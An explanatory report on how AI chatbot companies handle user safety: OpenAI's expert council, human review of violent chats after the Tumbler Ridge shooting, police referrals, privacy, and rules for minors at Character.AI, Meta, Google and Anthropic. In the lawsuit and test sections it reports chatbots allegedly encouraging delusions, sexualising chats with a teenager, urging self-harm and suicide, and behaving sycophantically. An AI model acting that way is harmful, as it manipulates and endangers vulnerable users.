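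Advice can also constrain a company because it can be used as evidence in court. If OpenAI had released the feature and a dependent user had died, the family's lawyers would have asked for records of the January meeting. A unanimous warning from the company's own experts would have been strong evidence in a negligence claim that the harm was foreseeable. This works only if someone writes the advice down, and it gives a cautious company a reason not to seek advice.

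Critics can reply that the arrangement lets OpenAI benefit from the experts' reputations whether or not it listens to them. OpenAI named them in a public announcement and credited them when it described new safeguards, but it did not announce that they opposed adult content. Without the leak, a parent reading about the new feature would have known that OpenAI had a wellbeing council and might reasonably have assumed that the council approved. Publishing the council's advice would address this problem better than giving it a private veto, since outsiders couldn't tell whether the council had ever used the veto.

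Members can resign if OpenAI ignores them, but the public learns very little from a resignation without a stated reason, and members who signed a confidentiality agreement may not be free to give one. A right to publish a dissent would inform users and protect the members' reputations. It might also make OpenAI more guarded when it briefs the council, though the company could keep unreleased product details private and still publish the council's conclusion.

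### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a dated list of the council's recommendations, with OpenAI's response to each. The overall acceptance rate would mean little, because OpenAI can follow some advice, such as advice on the tone of an alert to parents, with almost no effect on its business. If it accepted 18 of 20 recommendations in a year but rejected the two that would have reduced its users or revenue, the rate would be 90 per cent, yet the council would have constrained nothing that mattered to the business. The informative cases are those in which the council's advice conflicts with OpenAI's commercial interests.

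A company can consult experts after it has already made a decision. In January the council objected to a plan that Altman had announced three months earlier. Records of when OpenAI first asked the council about a feature, and what changed afterwards, would help readers judge whether the advice shaped the product. OpenAI could also publish the members' pay and terms of appointment, and explain why two names no longer appear on its list, without revealing anything about future products.

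OpenAI has said that research will come before any decision on the shelved plan for adult content. If it publishes that research and the council's opinion of it before reviving the plan, outsiders will be able to judge whether the evidence answers the objections about dependence and minors. Reviving the plan without publishing either would give them good reason to think that the business conditions of March 2026 influenced the decision to shelve it more than those objections did.

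## Human review of dangerous chats and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's staff have to decide what to do when a user's conversation suggests that someone may die. They faced this decision in June 2025 with a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and banned the account without telling the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for calling the police, and seven families sued.

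### From a flag to a decision

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company's software searches conversations and account behaviour using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material. When the software flags something, a trained reviewer reads the messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.

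The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Investigators rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person opening new ones. Users can appeal.

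Reviewers need the surrounding conversation because a single message can look more or less dangerous than it is. A reviewer will dismiss an alarming threat if the twenty chapters before it show that it belongs to a crime novel. A question about when a school opens looks harmless until the reviewer sees weeks of messages about revenge.

The "safety summaries" that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 give the chatbot some of the same context. In OpenAI's tests that ran across several conversations, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others and 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. That accuracy may be enough to make a chatbot more careful, but a reviewer deciding whether to call the police would still need to read the original messages.

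### Threats to others and threats to oneself

Under OpenAI's rules in August 2025, a small team reviewed conversations in which the company detected a user planning to harm others. The team could ban the account and refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. If a user talked about suicide, ChatGPT suggested a helpline, but OpenAI did not refer the case to the police because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

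There are good reasons for the difference. The possible victim of an attack has not agreed to any risk and usually knows nothing about it. A suicidal person may have confided in ChatGPT only because they thought nobody else would find out, and sending armed officers can make a crisis worse. But an adult who describes a plan to die by suicide that night may have told no one except the chatbot. Doctors also protect their patients' privacy, but in most places they can break confidentiality to save a patient's life.

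Some people are a danger to both themselves and others, as Alex Taylor was when he threatened violence and planned to provoke the police into shooting him. A rule that treats the two dangers separately gives a reviewer little guidance in such a case.

OpenAI has since changed what it does about both dangers:

| | August 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to others | Reviewers may ban the user and may refer an imminent threat to the police | OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or time |
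| Suicide risk, adult | ChatGPT suggests a helpline; no referral to the police | OpenAI may also notify a contact the user has chosen |
| Suicide risk, teenager | As for adults | OpenAI may also alert a parent whose account is linked |

In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon introduce a trusted contact feature, which lets an adult name someone for OpenAI to notify when the user may need support. The company was still testing the feature in April and introduced it that spring. Notifying this contact intrudes less on privacy than calling the police, because the user has chosen the person and agreed in advance.

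The OECD incident database entry *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) lists privacy breaches, misuse of sensitive data and failure to send an alert in a critical situation as possible harms of the trusted-contact feature. The feature also depends on people setting it up before they need it. Someone who has withdrawn from friends and family may have nobody to name, and someone who named their partner may later become afraid of them.

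### How many false alarms reviewers have to read

Even an accurate classifier creates a great deal of work when few users are in danger. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a chatbot has a million users and that 0.15 per cent of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk. The classifier catches 90 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 correct flags

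998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alarms

Only about 12 per cent of the 11,335 flags concern someone at risk, and the classifier misses another 150 people. If each flag takes five minutes to read, reviewing them all takes about 945 hours, a week's work for 24 people. At the same rates, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would produce 13.6 million flags a week and require about 28,000 full-time reviewers.

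A company can reduce reviewers' work by running a second, stricter classifier on the flagged conversations. If it keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and removes 95 per cent of the false alarms, 1,215 correct flags and about 500 false ones remain. Reviewers then have 85 per cent less to read, and about 71 per cent of it concerns someone at risk. But the two classifiers together miss 285 people at risk, compared with 150 for the first alone, and reviewers don't see those people's conversations.

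Planned violence is much rarer than suicidal thinking, so a larger share of the flags for it would be false. If ten of the million users were planning an attack, the first classifier would flag nine of them along with about 10,000 others, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. No company could responsibly send those flags straight to the police, which is the main argument for human review.

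A "tiny group" at OpenAI has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living".

Even a small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and the team can read 900, it has 3,000 unread flags after a month, and a new one waits more than three days to be read. Reading the most serious flags first helps the people in those conversations, but it lengthens the wait for everyone the software ranked lower, including anyone it ranked wrongly. A three-day wait may not matter if a user has been vaguely angry for months, but it makes the review too late for someone with a plan for that evening.

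The work can also harm the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. False alarms also make mistakes more likely, because a reviewer who dismisses flags all day may come to expect the next one to be false. In the first example above, a reviewer would see about seven false alarms for every real case.

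### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, after the user had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Employees reviewed the flag before the shooting, in time to act on it. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and later explained that the messages had not met its standard for a police referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

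On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at the town's secondary school, then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It also discovered that the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban.

OpenAI's decision in June is easier to criticise in hindsight. Many people write about shootings because they are frightened, angry or working on a story, and almost none of them go on to kill anyone. OpenAI's leaders may also have applied the standard correctly, since an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. If so, the standard was at fault, because a test of imminence suits an emergency call about an attack that night but can miss a person who thinks about one for months before settling on a date.

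The ban is harder to defend as a response to possible violence. It blocked one account and warned no one who could have visited the user, spoken to the family or checked for guns. If the messages were serious enough for a ban, and several trained employees wanted to call the police, the company had reason to consider a step between a ban and an emergency referral. For example, it could have asked the police whether they already had concerns about the user.

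The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said officers had been to the home several times over mental health problems and had once seized firearms there, which they later returned to their owner. Police could therefore have connected a report from OpenAI with what they already knew. The report might not have prevented the shooting, since officers could have visited again, found no crime and left, but it would have given them a chance to act that they did not otherwise have.

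### The apology, the lawsuits and the new criteria

Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have referred the account to the police under the new ones. In April, Altman apologised in a letter to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police.

Seven families sued OpenAI in California that month. They allege that the company knew the user was dangerous and that its leaders overruled employees who wanted to warn the police. OpenAI responded that it has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards. The apology and the statement to the Canadian government may help the families persuade a jury that the earlier standard was too strict. But courts often stop plaintiffs from using later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, to avoid discouraging companies from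 making them.

Under the new criteria OpenAI described in April 2026, reviewers can find a credible risk even if a user hasn't told the chatbot whom they intend to attack, how or when. OpenAI also wrote that month that it notifies the police of imminent threats, whereas in August 2025 it had written only that it "may" refer them. It still requires the risk to be imminent, and it has not published the structured criteria its investigators use, so outsiders can't tell how many of the conversations it dismissed in 2025 would lead to a referral now.

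OpenAI staff were apparently worried about other cases besides Tumbler Ridge. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 2 May in which employees raised alarms about the company's failures to report violence.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about one for every six million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. Without these, the figure could mean that OpenAI has become much quicker to call the police, or that it still calls them very rarely.

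OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities allege that over two months he used ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

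By those dates, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter it was describing. The case shows that a report from a company in California can lead to a detention in Brazil, but it is not one of the 200. It is also unclear whether the referral stopped an attack. The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

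That last complaint matters beyond his case, because a suspect's messages may look quite different beside the replies that prompted them. The chat logs of people with delusions suggest that a chatbot can keep a violent conversation going. Sending the police the whole exchange would be fairer to the user. It would also show what the chatbot had contributed, which OpenAI might prefer not to disclose.

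On the same day, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The Raines want a court to order a similar cut-off for conversations about methods of suicide. Ending a conversation stops ChatGPT from helping with a plan or encouraging it, but the user can still pursue the plan elsewhere. OpenAI would then not see any further warning signs, as may have happened after it banned the Tumbler Ridge account.

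ChatGPT will also no longer reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, even if the details are available elsewhere online. Would-be attackers often study earlier attacks, so this may deny them some useful information, but historians and reporters with ordinary reasons for asking will lose it too. ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on an alert for temporary pauses.

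OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing any particular figures. The number of referrals alone would be hard to interpret, because it rises when OpenAI catches more real threats or reports more harmless people. Readers would also need to know how many referrals the police considered credible, and how many attacks involved a user whom OpenAI had flagged but not reported.

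### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

American law does not generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. A person who overhears a threat in a bar, for example, usually has no legal duty to call the police. But courts make exceptions for some relationships. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* concerned a student who told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and then killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

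OpenAI can argue that it is nothing like a therapist because it has never met or examined its more than one billion users. The families can answer that the court based the duty on the therapist's knowledge of the danger and ability to act on it, and that OpenAI had both, since its employees had read the messages and discussed calling the police. But California has since limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims, so even a therapist might have escaped liability if the Tumbler Ridge user never named the school or a person.

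OpenAI faces a related claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

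The first of these arguments is more plausible in the Florida case than in the Tumbler Ridge case. Unless evidence emerges that an employee saw the Florida gunman's conversations, the plaintiff has to argue that OpenAI *should* have known about them, which would mean that it had a duty to search for such messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was looking for other problems, such as fraud. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had searched for such messages and found them, and its staff had discussed them.

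If courts find a duty only where a company actually knew of the danger, they will give companies a reason not to review conversations, because a chatbot maker that never reviewed any could always say it didn't know. A duty based on what a company should have known avoids this problem, but courts would then have to decide how much of a billion people's private conversations a careful company would search.

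The penalties also affect how many innocent people end up talking to the police. If a company faces heavy penalties for missed warnings and none for false ones, its safest policy is to report almost everything. With the invented figures above, that would mean more than a thousand reports for each real attacker. A narrower duty to report only threats that a trained reviewer had judged credible would not push the company to report every flag. It would have covered Tumbler Ridge if the employees who wanted to call the police had judged the threat credible.

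### Privacy objections

OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it could refer users to the police. Critics said this contradicted Altman's recent argument that conversations with ChatGPT deserved the kind of privacy people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025) reproduces this and other objections from the technology site Futurism. Futurism also asked how OpenAI would know a user's exact location, and how it would stop "swatters", who could pose as someone else and type threats so that armed police raid that person's home.

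Therapists sometimes have to break confidentiality over a threat, so the comparison with a therapist helps OpenAI more than its critics suggest. But a therapist decides after talking to the patient and asking what they meant, while OpenAI's reviewer has only text. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, can have frequent, unwanted thoughts about hurting someone they love, which horrify them and which they don't want to act on. A therapist would usually recognise the condition, but a reviewer with five minutes might think the person intends to hurt someone. If people with such thoughts learn that a stranger may report them, they could stop describing their symptoms to ChatGPT, and some may never have told anyone else.

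The risk of swatting is easier to reduce. A hoaxer will often use a new account and make an explicit threat within a few messages, whereas someone who poses a real danger may have a longer chat history. Reviewers can consider this difference, and OpenAI can tell the police how confident it is that the account belongs to the person named. Neither precaution is reliable if the hoaxer has broken into the victim's account.

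A different kind of human review became public in September 2026. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages, some of which contained sensitive personal details, to help improve OpenAI's models. Hundreds of outside contractors worked on the project, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). OpenAI anonymises the conversations but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible.

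Two users filed a proposed class action that month. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The case may depend largely on what OpenAI told its users and what they understood. Many people know that a company can use their conversations for training but may imagine that only software reads them.

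The suit concerns quality review, which is harder to justify than safety review. A contractor who rates an anonymised answer about a divorce is helping OpenAI improve its product, and OpenAI could do much of that work with chats from volunteers or paid testers. Those chats can't be substituted in safety review, because the reviewer has to read the conversation of the particular person who may be in danger and be able to identify them. A user could reasonably accept having their chats read in an emergency and still object to Project Lily.

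Most users will probably not make that distinction when they hear that strangers read their chats. Someone ashamed of a suicidal thought may keep quiet in either case, so careless quality review can also make safety review less effective. OpenAI could reduce the damage by asking users separately for permission to let contractors read their conversations, and by telling them plainly that safety staff may read flagged ones even if they refuse.

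## How Character.AI, Meta, Google and Anthropic responded

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added safeguards for them, while the companion app Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters but let them keep using its general assistant. Google offers Gemini to minors with extra protections, and Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude.

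### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters, such as a video-game hero or an imitation of a celebrity, and talk to them or to other users' characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google. It grew to more than 20 million users, and many of those who created characters were young, according to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026).

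Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into sexualised conversations, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

Garcia also sued Google and the two founders. Weeks before she filed, Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of colleagues had returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had not designed or managed the app. But both founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting Character.AI, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

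In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. She accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. In her view, the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

The judge's ruling allowed Character.AI to offer a better explanation later. The company could have argued that its chatbots express the developers' choices about training and instructions, much as a front page expresses an editor's. Garcia could have answered that nobody at the company chose, or even read, what a character wrote to her son. The argument based on users' rights may be stronger, since a reader can value a text regardless of how it was produced.

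A filing of 7 January 2026 shows that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies did not admit liability in the filings (Fortune, 2026). The case ended before a jury could decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death or an appeal court could review Conway's ruling on speech.

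### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Before the settlement, Character.AI had tried parental controls, stricter content filters and a separate version for teenagers. On 29 October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. Teenagers could keep their accounts, and the company promised them a new experience without open-ended chat.

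Until the cutoff, minors could chat for up to two hours a day. Character.AI introduced its own age prediction software to find minors who had not given their real age, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but the plan for checking ages immediately drew questions, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports.

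Removing the feature had a practical advantage over making it safer, because users had created more than 10 million characters and no company could test how each would respond to a lonely 14-year-old over several weeks.

There is little evidence on whether the ban has protected anyone. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the app's age limits as weakly enforced and easy to get around by giving a false age. However, the evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers seem to have gathered it before the ban took effect. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), interviews with children about age checks on social media suggest the problem will persist. Many children thought companies enforced the rules only superficially. One child, who thought TikTok had their correct age, "wasn't affected at all".

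Researchers who studied young people on Character.AI argue in The Week that the ban ended creative and playful experiments as well as dangerous conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some described AI companions as a source of comfort or a way to rehearse difficult conversations. Others described dependence, trouble at school and spending time with a chatbot instead of friends. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent users from feeling guilt or grief.

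Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment and distress, so their sample cannot show how common either is among teenagers. But the posts suggest that a sudden withdrawal could hurt the most attached users, whom a ban is most meant to protect. Character.AI gave teenagers 27 days' notice, with a daily limit in the meantime, which was gentler than switching off the characters overnight.

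Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025, the year of the ban, Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve and injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. That is hopeful but weak evidence, because one reporter can try only a few of the millions of characters.

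### Bankruptcy and the future of the ban

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and did not mention the ban. Its accounts suggest a cause other than the loss of teenage users.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had peaked at $5.3 million a month, so even its best month would not have covered an average month of computing in 2026, before staff and legal costs. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company also told the court that the business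 was unsustainable even without its legal costs. The company was losing money long before the ban, though the ban may have reduced its revenue.

The bankruptcy also put the ban in doubt. Forty attorneys general warned the court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract for bidders, filed in November, included none of the nine conditions the states had set.

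On 2 December the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to take over the platform for more than $32 million, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This protects the private conversations of users the company knows to be minors. But if a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the age software missed it, their account and all their chats would go to the buyer. The buyer has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the announcement contains no specific promise to keep the ban.

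### Meta's rules and its AI characters

Meta offers AI characters on apps such as Instagram, as well as a general assistant. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal policy document that permitted Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with underage users (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*). Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages, which it called erroneous.

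Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with a child, whereas ChatGPT's alleged replies to Adam Raine broke OpenAI's rules. A company can correct a written rule in a day. But testing only whether a model follows its rules would never have found the problem with Meta's rules, so someone has to review the rules themselves.

By October 2025 Meta had restricted teenagers to a small group of AI characters that covered subjects such as sport and education and avoided romance. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would also be able to block particular characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them. Parents would see the topics their children discussed but not the full chats, and they could not turn off the general assistant, according to Fortune (2025). They could already limit a teenager's total time on the app to as little as 15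 minutes a day.

Meta based its standard for replies to teenagers partly on film ratings for ages 13 and over. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, it clarified that the association had neither rated nor endorsed anything on Instagram. Film ratings cover what a scene contains, so they can help a company exclude sexual material from a chatbot's replies but not judge whether a teenager is becoming too attached to the chatbot.

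On 23 January 2026, before its new parental controls covered its AI characters, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* connects the pause to criticism of flirtatious chats with minors. Meta said it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. The pause covers anyone who gave a teenage birthday and people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software flags as likely teenagers. It was still in force in July 2026, with no date for the characters' return. The following month, Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers and social media, in a deal that Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark.

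Teenagers can still use Meta's assistant. They are probably more likely to start a romance with a character that has a name and a personality than with an assistant, so the pause should reduce that risk. It does less to reduce dependence in general, since ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used heavily, is also a general assistant.

### Gemini, minors and the Gavalas suit

Google opened its chatbot to teenagers in late 2023, and in 2025 it began letting children under 13 use Gemini through accounts their parents manage. Common Sense Media rated both versions "high risk" in September 2025, concluding that they were essentially the adult product with some safety features added. Google has replaced its models since then, so the rating reflects the company's approach to the problem more than how Gemini answers teenagers today.

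The best-known suit over Gemini concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who started using the chatbot in August 2025 and died by suicide on 2 October. His father sued Google in March 2026, in what appears to be the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

The father alleges that Gemini persuaded Gavalas that it was conscious, that they were in love and that he had to free it from captivity, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide …, suit alleges*. It also allegedly convinced him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. According to the suit, Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026). After the mission failed, the chatbot allegedly urged him to take his own life.

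Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. OpenAI gave a similar reply to the Raines, but such referrals do not rule out harmful messages elsewhere in a conversation. Reminding Gavalas that Gemini was an AI would also do little to help him, since he already believed it was a conscious AI.

Independent tests make the allegations plausible without confirming them. Moore, Mock and colleagues had models continue delusional conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google offered in 2025, did worse than GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Gemini did help Allan Brooks give up his belief, but he brought Gemini a theory from another chatbot, whereas Gavalas had been talking to Gemini for about two months. Protections for minors would not have helped either man, so preventing cases like these depends on how safe the ordinary version is.

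### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be at least 18 because it considers younger people at greater risk from chatbot conversations. Users confirm their age when they sign up. If a user later writes that they are under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. In late 2025 it was developing another classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. As written, this policy is stricter than OpenAI's system, which was slow to act when testers said they were 13. Anthropic gave no figures for how many minors it finds or misses.

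Anthropic runs a separate classifier that looks for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including in fiction. When it detects them, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or local services. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of verified helplines in more than 170 countries. The banner does not depend on what Claude writes, so users can see a helpline number even when Claude offers only sympathy, a failure that independent testers found to be common in chatbots.

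Anthropic also has a procedure for cases that reach it in other ways, such as through a report from a user or someone else. Anthropic says its staff then assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. Brooks's messages to OpenAI's support staff were a report that needed such a procedure.

### Claude's scores on crisis and sycophancy tests

In late 2025 Anthropic published test results for its Claude 4.5 models, of which Opus was the largest and Haiku the smallest. The table compares them with an earlier model, Opus 4.1, where Anthropic gave a figure for it.

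| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message showing a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Longer conversation about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 86% | 78% | |
| Real conversation in which an older model had sometimes replied badly | 36% | 91% | 73% | |
| Correcting course in a real conversation that may have been sycophantic | | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

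Opus 4.1 answered nearly every standalone message appropriately but handled almost half of the longer conversations badly. OpenAI had found a similar gap in GPT-4o. Anthropic's newer models narrowed the gap considerably, though Opus 4.5 still fell short in about one in seven longer conversations. Anthropic also tested whether the models refused harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, and found that they refused fewer than one in a thousand.

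The sycophancy results are harder to interpret. In simulated conversations, the 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 for flattery and for encouraging delusions. But when they took over real conversations from older models, they seldom corrected course. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It still saw significant room for improvement, and it suspected a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy. Training Haiku 4.5 to push back more made it better at correcting course, but testers sometimes found the pushback excessive. A model that avoids flattery from the start but rarely stops once it has begun would protect most people, but it would do little for someone already weeks into a delusion.

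Anthropic's later models have not improved steadily. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than their predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai. Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, but Anthropic found that some replies meant to make a risky activity less dangerous were too long and detailed. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models, and Anthropic said the system prompt again helped. Progress on sycophancy was clearer. Anthropic reported that, after targeted training, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for guidance about relationships.

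Changing the system prompt protects only people who use Claude through that prompt. A company that builds a companion app on Claude writes its own instructions, so its users may be less protected.

Anthropic designed and graded most of these tests itself. In an outside assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offers crisis resources when a tester signals self-harm and persists if the tester pushes back or changes the subject. It still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because Claude can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to other help.

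### Where excluded teenagers go

All of these companies have to work out who is under 18, but they do different things with the answer.

| Approach | What the company has to do | What a teenager can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the riskiest feature (Character.AI, Meta's characters) | Give up teenagers' use of it, and manage the withdrawal for those who are attached | Use the rest of the app, claim to be an adult, or find another companion app |
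| Offer a restricted version (ChatGPT for Teens, Gemini) | Build, test and maintain a second set of safeguards | Stay, or claim to be an adult to avoid the restrictions |
| Admit only adults (Claude) | Find and remove minors, and forgo them as customers | Claim to be an adult, or use another chatbot |

Adults-only access requires the least work from a company that has never served teenagers, because the company does not have to decide how a chatbot should discuss sex with a 13-year-old or when to alert a parent. Character.AI, by contrast, had to take away something that many of its users loved. A restricted version for teenagers requires the most ongoing work, and the tests of ChatGPT for Teens show how easily parts of it can fail. If a company cannot make its safeguards reliable, keeping teenagers out is the more honest choice.

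The drawback of excluding teenagers is that those who get in anyway receive the adult product, with no parental alerts or limits. They also have a reason to hide their age, even in a crisis. A 15-year-old who tells Claude about suicidal thoughts may lose the account by mentioning their age or school year, whereas on ChatGPT revealing their age should eventually bring more protection. Anthropic could reduce this problem by showing the crisis banner and giving the teenager time to reach someone before closing the account.

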